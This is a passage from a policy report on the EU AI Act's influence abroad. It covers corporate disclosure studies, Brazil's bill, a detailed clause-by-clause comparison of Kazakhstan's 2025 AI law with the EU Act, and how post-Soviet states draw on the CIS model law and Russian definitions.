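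The Foundation used a language model to search annual reports, policies and company websites for explicit statements, and staff checked at least a tenth of the sample. The Foundation mostly chose companies with a high market value and many employees. Such companies are more likely to sell in Europe and to publish documents about AI, so the share among all companies is probably lower than 7%.

Citing the Act also doesn't show that a company complies with it, let alone that it does so worldwide. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but where a company is based doesn't determine whether the Act applies. A Californian company with European customers has to follow the Act for those customers. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* therefore separates the law's reach over foreign companies from other kinds of Brussels effect. Bradford's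 de facto effect would require the Californian company to apply the EU's rules to customers in countries such as Brazil or Japan too, and a mention of the Act in an annual report isn't evidence that it does.

A company's mention of the Act doesn't prove that it complies with the high-risk rules, which don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Companies also publish plans more readily than controls. In the whole sample, 40% report that a board or committee oversees AI, but 72% report no assessment of AI's impact, and only 12.4% report a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems. According to Hajdari, companies that cite the Act do well on strategy and board oversight, but even among those most engaged with it, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Some companies may do such checks without publishing them. To measure compliance, researchers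 would need test records or evidence of changes in the products.

The evidence is somewhat better for the companies that make the largest models. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to keep access to the European market. Since they sell much the same models everywhere, some of this work probably reaches users outside Europe, though they might have done part of it without the EU.

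Another study, *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), found almost no sign of the Act in 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 developers in five countries, up to August 2025. Only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act explicitly, in a supplementary document. The GDPR's influence was far more visible. Five developers, including China's DeepSeek, named a "data controller", a GDPR term.

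A privacy policy is a much more natural place to cite a privacy law than to cite the AI Act, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in the last month of the study. The study also left out the main policies of Google and Meta because they cover those companies' whole business. Developers sometimes follow a law without naming it. Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI had replaced references to California's privacy act with "local law" so that one passage could cover several states. Counting citations can therefore miss some of a law's influence. It can also overstate that influence when a developer mentions a law in passing without changing its practices.

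The same documents contain evidence that developers split their services by market. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and in February 2025 xAI moved its passages on European privacy rights into a European addendum. Developers can easily give Europeans different legal terms, even if everyone uses the same model.

### Governments that must adopt the Act and governments that choose to

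Some countries outside the EU have little choice about following the Act. Norway is putting it into national law as a member of the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to three neighbouring countries. Candidates for EU membership face a similar obligation. CNTI's *Europe and Central Asia*, a regional survey by a research centre on news and technology, notes that Serbia and Ukraine will have to pass laws that align with the Act. Because these countries have to follow the Act to be in the single market or join the EU, their doing so is poor evidence that they think it is a good law.

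Voluntary copying is a better test of the Act's appeal, and governments have copied the Act less than they copied the GDPR. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on European and transatlantic policy, counted the imitators some time after South Korea passed its law in December 2024. She found two laws in Peru that echo the EU's and only two countries, Canada and Brazil, drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill had already lapsed by then. The count also depends on how much similarity a researcher requires. Privacy Laws & Business cites Chile's legislature as one that has followed the Act to a significant extent, but Chile is not on Bologa's list.

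Since then, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed laws with risk levels that resemble the EU's. Of the six countries outside the EU with a national AI law, three (Peru, Vietnam and Kazakhstan) have visibly borrowed the Act's structure. South Korea took some of the Act's language about risk and transparency but not its heavy checks before a product goes on sale. Japan and El Salvador mainly wanted to promote AI. The UK and Switzerland have passed no comparable law.

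Bologa mentions several explanations for the lack of interest. The Act combines product audits, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute, which even EU lawyers find hard to interpret. It makes companies pay for much of the compliance work before they can sell anything. The EU also moved ahead of international talks on AI, while many governments expected the technology to bring more benefits than risks. None of this stopped Vietnam, whose legislators could take the parts of the Act they wanted.

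### Brazil's bill

Among the countries still legislating, Brazil is the most important test of the Act's influence, because it is large and had already passed a privacy law inspired by the GDPR. A bill introduced in its Senate in 2023 sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. Like the EU Act, it bans systems in the top group and places the heaviest duties on those in the next.

The drafters also added to the EU's model. People affected by high-risk systems would be able to contest a decision and ask for a human to review it, whereas the EU Act itself gives them only a right to an explanation. The maximum fines are much lower than the EU's.

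The bill became weaker on its way through the Senate. Bologa reports that industry pressure had weakened some of the provisions on high-risk systems. Before the vote, senators also removed social media companies' content recommendation systems from the high-risk list. The EU's list doesn't include most such systems either, so this change brought the bill closer to the EU Act.

The Senate approved the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The Ukrainian parliament's 2026 survey still describes it as a bill. It protects nobody until the deputies pass it and a Brazilian authority enforces it, though its supporters can already cite it as proof that the EU's ideas spread. Domestic politics also weakened the bill. A country can copy a duty into its first draft and drop it long before the final vote, so researchers who compare only first drafts with the EU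 Act will overestimate how much safety law has spread.

### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung made the most detailed forecast of the Act's influence abroad when the Act was still a proposal and had no chapter on general-purpose models. They tentatively concluded that both de facto and de jure Brussels effects were likely for parts of the law. They expected the de facto effect mainly in high-risk products and especially among large American technology companies. They estimated that high-risk products made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

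| Expected in 2022 | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will offer some EU-compliant medical devices, worker-management systems and legal software outside the EU | Too early to test, because the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Developers may build EU requirements into the large models on which others build products | The EU added duties for these models, and several American developers follow parts of its code of practice |
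| There is a modest chance that labels on chatbots and AI-made content will spread through companies | The EU's duties began in August 2026, after China had made its own labels compulsory in September 2025 |
| Countries that trade heavily with the EU are particularly likely to adopt similar rules | Norway and the candidate countries have to, but the UK and Switzerland have not |
| China is more likely than the United States to copy the EU | China still regulates AI through several separate laws and rules, and the United States has no general federal AI law |

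Other governments might adopt rules like the EU's through four channels. They might regard the EU's law as a good blueprint, or the EU might promote its approach in international negotiations. Companies that already follow EU rules could make it easier for their own governments to adopt similar ones, and the EU could attach conditions to trade. So far the blueprint channel explains most of the voluntary borrowing, including Brazil's and Vietnam's. The company channel has had little chance to work, since most of the costly duties don't apply yet.

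Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast is hard to refute because they limited it to "parts" of the law. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, predicted a more limited Brussels effect, which has been closer to what happened. But the delays affect both forecasts. If companies start selling EU-compliant medical software worldwide in 2028, Siegmann and Anderljung will have been right about the mechanism and wrong only about the timing, which they based on the EU's own plans.

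They also concluded that if the EU's rules were going to spread, their quality would matter to people everywhere, so the EU should make sure the rules addressed the risks of AI and could adapt to much more capable systems.

### Can the Act spread without its values?

Marco Almada and Anca Radu, two legal scholars whose work Crum discusses, warned in 2024 that the Act's form could spread further than the values the Act is supposed to protect.

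They argue that the EU wrote the AI Act largely as a product safety law because it has no general power to pass laws on fundamental rights but can pass laws to keep its single market working. The provider checks its system against technical requirements, usually without an outside inspector, and private standards bodies work out much of the detail. Product safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works reasonably well for a machine that might injure its operator, but badly for harms that are hard to express as a number, such as a loss of dignity, or that build up from many small intrusions.

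Other countries don't have the EU's constitutional problem and could protect these rights directly. But if they lack their own experts, or trust the EU's reputation, they may copy the product safety approach anyway. Companies and the public may also assume that a system that meets EU standards respects people's rights, and stop looking for harms the standards don't cover. Almada and Radu thought this second danger, which arises through companies, was more likely than the first.

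They saw the pursuit of influence in the negotiations on an AI treaty at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Early drafts of the treaty started from principles such as equality and human dignity, and could have made up for some of the Act's weaknesses, but the EU's negotiators had instructions to keep the treaty compatible with the Act. The wish for influence had also affected the Act itself. According to Brookings, EU lawmakers had cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass it quickly.

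For governments, Brazil's bill is some evidence against the argument, because its drafters borrowed the Act's risk levels and added rights of their own. For companies, the evidence is too weak to tell. The disclosure data fit the worry, since many more companies report board oversight of AI than report checks on human rights, which only 7% do. But many of these companies don't cite the Act at all, so relying on it can hardly explain their neglect of rights.

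Crum doubts that any single law will become the world's model. He proposes a different theory, "experimentalist governance", which the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed. It applies when several governments face the same problem, none knows the best solution and none can set the rules for the rest. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems useful. Their rules may grow more alike, or stay different if their circumstances differ.

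Crum finds the same openness in the Act itself. It leaves many standards to be set later, and it requires companies to document and justify their choices more often than it prescribes what to choose. National authorities mostly supervise high-risk systems, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and either approach may turn out to work better. Crum argues that other countries can't easily copy a law that is still changing, although they may well copy its bans, which are more concrete.

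Crum's theory fits the selective borrowing by Brazil and Vietnam better than Bradford's does. The EU has also borrowed from others, closely following the OECD's definition of an AI system. But almost any pattern short of wholesale copying would fit Crum's theory. Mutual learning also requires results, and AI laws have produced few so far. If Crum is right, the EU should eventually change its own rules in response to what other countries find.

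## What did Kazakhstan take from the EU AI Act, and what did it change?

Kazakhstan's parliament received a bill on artificial intelligence on 5 February 2025, and the president signed the law on 17 November. It took effect on 18 January 2026. Several versions of the text survive from those nine months, and they show what the drafters borrowed from the EU AI Act and which parts they later removed.

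### Who drafted the law

Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, a member of the lower house (the Mazhilis), led the working group. Deputies worked on the bill with ministry officials, lawyers, economists and IT specialists. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Sets Stage for AI Regulation with New Draft Law* lists the organisations that took part, including the national chamber of entrepreneurs, the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom, two IT associations and Yandex Qazaqstan, the local business of the Russian technology company Yandex. The list includes no consumer or human rights group, but it may be incomplete.

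Officials were open about the EU's influence. Sholpan Saimova, who heads a centre at the Institute of Parliamentarism, a state research body, told the newspaper that the EU Act was "already a model for countries like Kazakhstan". She also wanted the law to suit national conditions. In Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan “On Artificial Intelligence”*, the law firm GRATA International thought the EU Act was part of the bill's foundation.

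Kazakhstan's ban on social scoring is worded much like the EU's. The EU bans rating people "over a certain period of time" by their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted" characteristics. The Kazakh ban has the same time phrase and nearly the same three adjectives. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had only "known or predicted", so the Kazakh drafters probably worked from the final Act. If so, they would have seen its chapter on general-purpose models, which has no counterpart in the Kazakh law.

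The drafters had other sources too. The Institute of Parliamentarism criticised an early draft's definition of AI and cited one from a Russian law as more complete. The Institute proposed its own wording, but the definition in the signed law is closer to the Russian one.

### The two laws side by side

The table follows the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as the president signed it. Parliament amended five passages in June 2026, including those on risk levels and audits. All five used terms from older legislation on information systems. The amending law began as a bill on road safety and driver training, according to records of the Senate of Kazakhstan (2026). The changes are therefore more likely to update terminology than to rewrite duties.

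| Matter | EU AI Act | Kazakh law |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Article 5: nine practices | Article 17(3): seven functions |
| Risk levels | Article 6 and Annex III: mainly by intended use | Article 17(1): by the consequences if the system fails or stops |
| Who classifies a system | The provider, who must document any claim to be exempt | The owner or holder |
| Risk management | Article 9: high-risk systems only, with testing | Article 18: all systems, with a yearly update but no specified tests |
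| Checks before use | Article 43: before sale, usually by the provider itself | Articles 19 and 20: an audit for those seeking a place on a "trusted" list |
| Human control | Article 14: providers must design high-risk systems for human oversight | Article 17(2): other laws set the rules for highly autonomous systems |
| AI-made content | Article 50: machine-readable marks, and labels on deepfakes | Article 21: a machine-readable mark and a warning that people can notice |

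### What Kazakhstan bans

Five of the EU's first eight bans appear in the Kazakh law in recognisable form: manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, sorting people by biometric data, and emotion recognition. The drafters changed all five, but the changes did not always weaken them. The EU bans manipulation only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, while in Kazakhstan the possibility of any harm is enough. An early Kazakh draft covered only methods that "significantly" distort a person's behaviour, but parliament removed that word.

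The EU bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Kazakhstan bans it everywhere unless the person consents. Kazakhstan's rule therefore protects shoppers more than the EU's does, but job applicants less, because someone who needs the job can hardly refuse consent.

The ban on social scoring changed more. The EU's ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. Kazakhstan copied the description of scoring but left out these conditions. Read literally, its ban covers almost any system that rates people over time by their personal characteristics, including ordinary credit scoring. The only limit is an exception for "cases provided for by the laws of the Republic of Kazakhstan".

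The ban on emotion recognition has the same exception. Because the exception refers to laws, a ministry can't create an exemption by order. But parliament can create one in a banking or policing law without amending the AI law. The AI law sets no conditions on these exemptions, such as proportionality or a judge's permission. A person who reads only the AI law can't tell how much these two bans cover.

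The parliament's early draft also banned fully autonomous systems, recognition databases built by indiscriminately collecting personal data from the internet or security cameras, and live biometric identification in public places unless another law allowed it. Tengrinews reported the first ban under the headline *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI*. None of the three bans was in the lower house's September 2025 text.

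Other provisions in Kazakh law cover one of them. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) reports that data protection rules now prohibit this kind of indiscriminate collection from public sources. The AI law also bans any AI system that collects personal data illegally. This protection is wider than the EU's in one respect, because the EU's ban covers only facial images.

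The ban on live identification has not returned to the AI law. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Kazakhstan* lists the Sergek camera network and a Safe City system among the country's criminal justice tools. Parliament may have wanted to protect such projects, although it could have authorised them under the draft's exception. The early draft did not include the EU's ban on predicting crimes from a person's profile.

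Kazakhstan also did not copy the EU Act's general exclusion of military and national security systems, though its law excuses the security services from giving data to the state's AI platform. Another Kazakh ban covers AI output that other laws prohibit, so it expands whenever parliament outlaws a new kind of content. The EU had to amend its Act in 2026 to extend its bans to a new kind of content.

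### Risk management and risk levels

Apart from the bans, Article 18 of Kazakhstan's law is the closest match to the EU Act. Under both laws, a company must manage risks continuously throughout a system's life. It must identify known and foreseeable risks, assess them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take targeted measures against them. Kazakhstan added a requirement for an update at least once a year and applied the duty to every AI system, while the EU applies it only to high-risk ones.

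However, the drafters left out most of the EU requirements that would show whether the company has done this well. A provider in the EU must test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds set in advance, use monitoring data collected after sale, and judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. A Kazakh company could argue that a short document, revised once a year, satisfies Article 18. The Legal 500 article similarly complained that most of the bill's provisions were declarative.

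The risk levels owe less to the EU. Kazakhstan classifies a system by what would happen if it broke down or stopped working:

- minimal risk: little effect on users
- medium risk: less efficient work, moral harm or material damage
- high risk: an emergency, or serious consequences for areas such as defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives

This way of classifying suits software that controls a power grid better than hiring software, which can do the most harm while running as intended. If a program unfairly rejects women, switching it off hurts nobody. A regulator could interpret "disruption" to include biased decisions, but the owner classifies the system first and has an incentive to choose a lower level. The approach probably comes from rules on information infrastructure, since the early draft would have put every high-risk AI system on the state's list of critical infrastructure.

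### Audits and highly autonomous systems

Government agencies in each sector compile lists of "trusted" high-risk systems, and owners need an audit to get a system listed. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan introduces mandatory audits for high-risk AI systems* describes 2026 rules on admission to these lists, although its title suggests a wider duty to audit. An applicant submits a request, proof of intellectual property rights and a positive audit report. Officials have ten working days to review the documents and another five to publish the entry.

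Private auditors carry out the audits under a 2018 order on information systems, according to EY's *Law on Artificial Intelligence Kazakhstan* (2025). For AI systems, they must also check that the training data are of good quality and lawfully used, and that the system has no banned functions. These checks are useful, but an owner who expects to fail can choose not to apply, because the AI law does not require a high-risk system to be on a list before it is used.

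Khamidullina and Greshnikov read the law more strictly and consider audits mandatory for high-risk systems that count as critical infrastructure. The AI law itself only requires such systems to meet the information security rules for state systems, so any audit requirement would have to come from those rules. The contrast with the EU is also smaller than it looks, because providers of hiring and credit software there assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. But they must do so before selling the product, and against much more detailed requirements.

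The law puts systems whose decisions no human can correct or cancel in a separate class, called highly autonomous. The early draft banned similar systems. The signed law instead leaves the rules for building and running them to other laws. It also requires owners and users to keep continuous control over their AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with permitting a system that nobody can correct.

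### A credit-scoring system under both laws

Suppose a bank in Paris and a bank in Almaty, Kazakhstan's largest city, buy the same software to score loan applicants and automatically reject those with low scores.

In Paris the software is high-risk because Annex III lists credit scoring. The developer can't claim an exemption, because the software profiles people. From 2 December 2027, the developer has to:

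- manage and test for risks
- examine the training data for bias
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- design the software so that a person can oversee and override it
- assess compliance before sale and register the system

The Paris bank has to:

- assess the effects on applicants' fundamental rights before first use
- assign trained staff to oversee the software, monitor it and keep its logs
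- tell applicants that it uses the software, and explain the software's role in a refusal if they ask

In Almaty the bank has to rule out a ban first. It could argue that credit scoring isn't social scoring, or look for another law that permits it. It then classifies the software. If the program stopped working, staff could assess applications by hand, so the bank could plausibly choose medium risk. Since 18 January 2026, it has had to:

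- manage risks and update its assessment every year
- protect the software against intruders and breakdowns
- keep the documents that the AI ministry requires for that kind of system
- provide a user agreement and user support
- tell customers that it uses AI to provide the service
- get a customer's explicit consent before automated processing that changes their legal rights, under data protection rules

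The Kazakh law also prohibits discrimination and calls for representative data, but it doesn't require a particular test for bias. It doesn't define developers or list their duties, although everyone involved in creating a system is liable according to their role. Khamidullina and Greshnikov see this as a serious gap, because the law doesn't distinguish a foreign supplier such as OpenAI from the local company that installs its model or the business that uses it.

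Under the signed law, a rejected applicant in Almaty may also have no right to learn how the decision process works or how to object. The early draft gave this right to everyone about whom an AI system helps make a decision. The signed law gives it to the "user", which it defines as someone who uses the system for a function or task. An applicant who deals with the software through the bank's app might qualify, but if a bank employee enters the details, the user is arguably the employee. The right to an explanation of a result also belongs to users, and partly depends on the user agreement.

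Khamidullina and Greshnikov nevertheless think a client could challenge a refusal based on wrong or discriminatory data. They expect the outcome to depend on how the developer trained the model and whether the bank could check the model and oversaw it properly. Compensation would be harder to win. They consider it virtually impossible under current law to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault for harm caused by machine learning.

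The Almaty applicant does benefit sooner, because Kazakhstan's duties started almost two years before the EU's duties on credit scoring. Until December 2027, an applicant in Paris depends mainly on the GDPR, which gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions.

### Penalties and supervision

Parliament added an article to the Code of Administrative Offences. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* describes two offences: misleading people by not disclosing that AI produced some content, and causing harm through the use of AI. If the second offence requires actual harm, a company that neglects risk management or runs a banned system may face no fine under this article until harm occurs. The EU can punish the breach itself, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules. Khamidullina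 and Greshnikov consider the Kazakh fines insignificant for medium-sized and large businesses, and expect reputational damage to matter more.

Compulsory insurance could have helped people who suffer harm. The early draft made insurance voluntary, and Tengrinews' *Senate sends AI law back to Mazhilis for revision* reports that senators wanted to make it compulsory. The signed text only refers to other laws on insurance.

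Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development both promotes and supervises AI. Its tasks under the AI law include setting policy, writing rules, supervising companies and listing the economic sectors that should adopt AI first. According to Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law Amendments in 2026* (2026), the ministry is currently also the data protection authority. If a popular AI service misuses data, the ministry has to investigate a service it has an interest in promoting. The European Commission has a similar double role for general-purpose models, but EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent.

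### The Digital Code and enforcement so far

The ministry also has to apply the AI law alongside the Digital Code, a broad law on data and digital technology that took effect on 12 July 2026, according to Moore Kazakhstan's *Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan*. During drafting, the Institute of Parliamentarism warned that the relationship between the two was unclear and suggested putting the AI rules into the Code or into a single law covering all sectors. GRATA International's *Digital Compliance 2026* reports systemic inconsistencies between the Code, the AI law and the data protection law.

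GRATA's lawyers describe online shops' recommendation feeds as a grey area. A shop may class its feed as low in autonomy because the customer decides whether to buy. The lawyers think this is wrong, because the system's job is to choose which products to show, and no employee approves each choice. The signed text bans the listed functions at every level of autonomy, so classing a feed as low in autonomy would not exempt it from the bans.

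There is little evidence yet of how the ministry or the courts apply the AI law. In June 2026 Khamidullina and Greshnikov wrote that court practice on personal data breaches, unlike that on AI, was well developed and that courts often ruled against companies. The AI law's ban on systems that process personal data illegally may be its most effective part, because courts already know how to apply the data rules behind it.

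### Sensible adaptation or weaker protection?

The comparative study *Artificial Intelligence and Law* argues for adapting the EU's rules. It considers three options for Kazakhstan: copying international rules, combining them with national ones, and regulating very little. Copying would make the law more predictable and easier to align with other countries' laws, but might overregulate a young industry. The study favors combining international and national rules, but acknowledges that this requires institutional capacity and coordination that Kazakhstan has not yet developed.

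Some of the changes fit this argument. Much of the AI that Kazakhs use comes from abroad, so putting duties on the local owner or holder lets the authorities enforce the rules against someone in the country. The ministry can change the required documents by order, without waiting for parliament. A general law also lets officials learn before they set the details. *The current state of legal regulation of artificial intelligence* (Rustembekova and Zhagalov, 2026) describes the country's AI rules as transitional, and parliament's quick amendments suggest that it is willing to revise them.

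Local conditions explain other changes less well. A small AI industry is no reason to let employers analyse the emotions of applicants who consent, or to give rights only to users instead of everyone affected by a decision. A shortage of inspectors is a good reason for simple rules, but the Kazakh risk levels are harder to check than the EU's list. An inspector using the EU's list can easily see that a program sorts job applications, while one disputing an owner's classification in Kazakhstan would have to predict what would happen if the program failed.

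## Where do other post-Soviet states get their AI rules?

Most former Soviet republics belong to the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), whose assembly of national parliaments writes model laws for its members. The assembly adopted a model law on AI technologies on 18 April 2025, while Kazakhstan's bill was still before parliament. Drafters in the region therefore had a template in Russian as well as the EU's.

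### How the CIS model law came about

The Interparliamentary Assembly (IPA CIS) has its headquarters in St Petersburg. Valentina Matviyenko, who chairs its council, is also the speaker of the upper house of Russia's parliament. The Assembly's staff first commission a text. Experts and parliaments then comment on it, a committee approves it, and the full Assembly votes on it. The Assembly adopted 32 model laws and other documents in 2025, according to its annual report, *Информация об итогах деятельности Межпарламентской Ассамблеи государств — участников СНГ в 2025 году* (2026).

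The Assembly hired the computer science centre of Belarus's academy of sciences to draft the AI law, and UIIP NAS of Belarus' *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025) confirms that the centre wrote the text. The centre's researchers and other Belarusian academics had signed up for the work in April 2023. They presented an outline on 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the EU AI Act. The outline, Ablomeiko, Ablomeiko, Belotserkovsky and colleagues' *Basic Provisions of the Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2024), cites only three sources: a guide to South Korean law, an academic paper on regulating AI and robots, and an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems.

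IPA CIS's *Work Continues on Draft Model Law on Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) reports that in September 2024 a working group discussed comments on the draft from Russia's digital ministry, the Assembly's lawyers, experts from Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Russia, and the AI regulation centre of Sberbank. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is majority state-owned and develops its own AI models, so it was commenting on rules that might one day apply to its own products. The Assembly's notice lists the commenters but not their proposals, so it doesn't show whether Sberbank weakened the text or only made it clearer. In March 2025 members of eight parliaments approved the draft in committee, according to IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025).

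Russia has more influence over this process than its single delegation suggests. The IPA CIS report says that the Russian side leads the drafting of model laws, and that committees of the State Duma, Russia's lower house, try to make them match Russian law as closely as possible.

### Safety provisions in the draft

In *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies* (2025), the Russian legal scholars Tereschenko and Tokolov analysed the draft shortly before the Assembly adopted it. The draft sorted AI systems into four groups: prohibited, high-risk, medium-risk (with transparency duties) and low-risk (with no specific duties).

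This is the EU's scheme. The high-risk group covers critical infrastructure, biometrics, education, employment, public services, policing, migration and the courts. These closely match the eight areas in Annex III of the EU AI Act and follow the same order, except that the first two are swapped. Independent drafters would be unlikely to produce such a similar list, so the 2024 outline almost certainly draws on the EU's text, though it doesn't cite it.

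The draft would also have prohibited AI that manipulates people, gives them social scores or sorts them by sensitive biometric data. Unlike the EU's bans, it would have covered AI that harms the environment. Developers, producers and operators would have had to regularly check the quality of their systems, including accuracy, robustness and reliability.

The draft covered AI technology from research to disposal, whereas the EU Act mostly exempts research done before a product goes on sale. Rules on research could matter for safety, because a dangerous model can be stolen before it is sold. But Tereschenko and Tokolov found almost no provisions in the draft for particular stages. They also criticised it for giving everyone involved the same duties. Even people who only funded research would have had to ensure the "maximum security" of people, society and the state, and manage risks at every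 stage. A court would struggle to decide which company had broken such a duty.

Like the EU, the drafters exempted military AI. Their 2024 outline had 64 articles, including some on testing, human oversight and compulsory insurance, but none of the headings mentioned general-purpose models.

### Which parliaments have used it

Seven parliaments told the Assembly in 2026 how they had used its model laws. The AI law appears in the accounts of three of them:

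- Kazakhstan: shared terminology, and principles such as human well-being, transparency and explainability
- Kyrgyzstan: one of eight model texts that drafters took into account in the country's Digital Code
- Russia: background material for parliamentary hearings, and a text to bear in mind when improving digital legislation

The accounts of Armenia, Belarus, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan don't mention it. The omission is most telling in Uzbekistan's account, because the country's Senate had examined 42 model laws and other documents from 2023–2025, and the country had just passed AI legislation.

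Even the three positive accounts are weak evidence of borrowing. The Assembly has an interest in showing that its work is useful, and it sometimes treats a law's similarity to a model law as evidence that the model was used. For example, it described a Kazakh law of March 2025 on military reserves as in harmony with a model law that it revised eight months later. Kazakhstan's AI bill reached parliament two months before the Assembly adopted the AI model law, although Kazakh experts had already commented on the draft model law. Shared principles such as transparency prove little either way, because the OECD and many governments had adopted them years earlier.

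### Tracing a definition

The table compares definitions of AI from four sources, because definitions are easier to trace than principles. It also includes the 2024 amendment to Russia's definition. Italics mark wording that matches either version of the Russian strategy, which President Putin first approved by decree in 2019. For the CIS, the table uses the drafters' outline of March 2024, which may differ from the text the Assembly adopted in April 2025.

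| Text | What AI is | Learning | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's strategy, 2019 | *a set of technological solutions* that *imitates human cognitive functions* | *includes self-learning* | at least *comparable to those of human intellectual activity* |
| The strategy as amended in 2024 | *the same* | not mentioned | *comparable to those of human intellectual activity, or superior* |
| CIS model law, outline of 2024 | *a set of technological solutions*, in the form of a complex cybernetic system, that *imitates human cognitive* properties | *includes self-learning* | no comparison with people |
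| Kazakhstan's law, November 2025 | a functional ability to *imitate human cognitive functions* | not mentioned | *comparable to those of human intellectual activity, or superior* |
| Uzbekistan's law, January 2026 | *a set of technological solutions* that *imitates human cognitive functions* | *includes self-learning* | *comparable to those of human intellectual activity* |

Uzbekistan's definition has all the main elements of Russia's 2019 text, in the same order. The definition that the EU and the OECD share has none of them and makes no comparison with people. The Uzbek definition almost certainly comes from the Russian one, specifically the 2019 version, because it includes self-learning and leaves out "or superior".

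Kazakhstan's definition of AI is closer to the one in Russia's amended strategy. The lower house's September 2025 text ends the definition with the same Russian wording the strategy uses, about results comparable or superior to a human's. An earlier Kazakh draft called AI an information and communication technology that can imitate or surpass human cognitive functions. The change is consistent with the Institute of Parliamentarism having praised a Russian definition during drafting.

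The wording doesn't show how the definition reached Uzbekistan. Uzbekistan used nearly the same definition in its AI strategy of October 2024, six months before the Assembly adopted the model law, so the adopted model law can't be the source. But Tereschenko and Tokolov found a similar definition in a 2023 CIS model law on digital health care. Uzbek drafters could have taken theirs from that law, from the Russian strategy or from an adviser who knew both.

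A shared definition is weak evidence of where a law's duties come from. Kazakhstan, for example, combined a Russian-style definition with bans from the EU. A shared definition doesn't show loyalty to Moscow either, because a drafter who works in Russian can copy a Russian sentence without translating it.

How a law defines AI can affect safety. If the definition requires results comparable to a person's, a company could argue that a very bad hiring program isn't AI. The EU's definition doesn't have this weakness. Kazakhstan's law partly addresses it by letting the AI ministry set criteria for what counts as an AI system.

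### Uzbekistan's law and ethics rules

Uzbekistan has no stand-alone AI law. The president signed amendments on 21 January 2026 that added AI provisions to older laws, chiefly the 2003 Law on Informatization. *Amendments and Additions Introduced to the Law "On Personal Data"*, by the law firm Vakhidov & Partners, summarises the amendments.

The main safeguard is that nobody may base a legally significant decision affecting people's rights and freedoms only on the output of an AI system. A housing office, for example, can't refuse an applicant just because a program gave them a low score. The news site Kun.uz describes human involvement as mandatory in such cases. Neither account mentions how closely the official has to check the program's work, so an official who approves every recommendation without reading it might still comply.

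This safeguard is older than modern AI. Russia's 2006 personal data law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the EU had a similar rule in its 1995 data protection directive. Uzbekistan could have borrowed it from either, or from one of the many other privacy laws that contain it.

The law's penalties are for misuse of personal data. Anyone who uses AI to process such data unlawfully, or to spread it in the media or online, faces a fine of about $1,690 to $3,380 and loses the equipment used. Rajabbayeva (2026), in *Uzbekistan Enacts Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also reports detention for up to 15 days, which the other two accounts don't mention. Website owners and bloggers must also stop others from using their pages for such unlawful processing. A fine of this size may deter a blogger but probably won't deter a large company.

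The digital ministry followed with ethics rules, which took effect on 17 June 2026. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, describes the rules as binding despite their name. Developers and the organisations that introduce AI systems must prevent bias, protect personal data, explain what their systems can and cannot do, and publish guidance for users. Users have a right to an explanation of the algorithms. A human must make the final decision, and the rules forbid relying on AI alone in health care, including for diagnosis.

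According to Vakhidov & Partners, the rules have no risk levels, so the same duties apply to a spam filter as to a program that detects tumours. Read literally, the rules require a person to make the final decision about every email the filter blocks. A ministry is unlikely to enforce that, and neither law firm mentions a penalty for breaking the rules.

Uzbekistan seems to require less labelling than Kazakhstan. It requires developers to tell users that AI output may be wrong, but none of these accounts mentions a duty to mark AI-generated images or video, which Kazakhstan imposes.

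### Kyrgyzstan, Belarus and Russia

Kyrgyzstan put its AI rules into a broad Digital Code. The Code has a category of AI systems of "heightened danger" and leaves it to the cabinet to set the requirements for them. The Eurasian Development Bank's *Искусственный интеллект в повестках стран — участниц ЕАБР* (2026) lists what these must cover:

- risk management
- openness, explainability, human control, accuracy, reliability and digital resilience
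- the quality of the data
- technical documentation

The list closely follows the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 of the EU Act, but leaves out automatic record-keeping. The Assembly counts the Code as a use of its model law, but the ideas in this list come from the EU, either directly or through the CIS.

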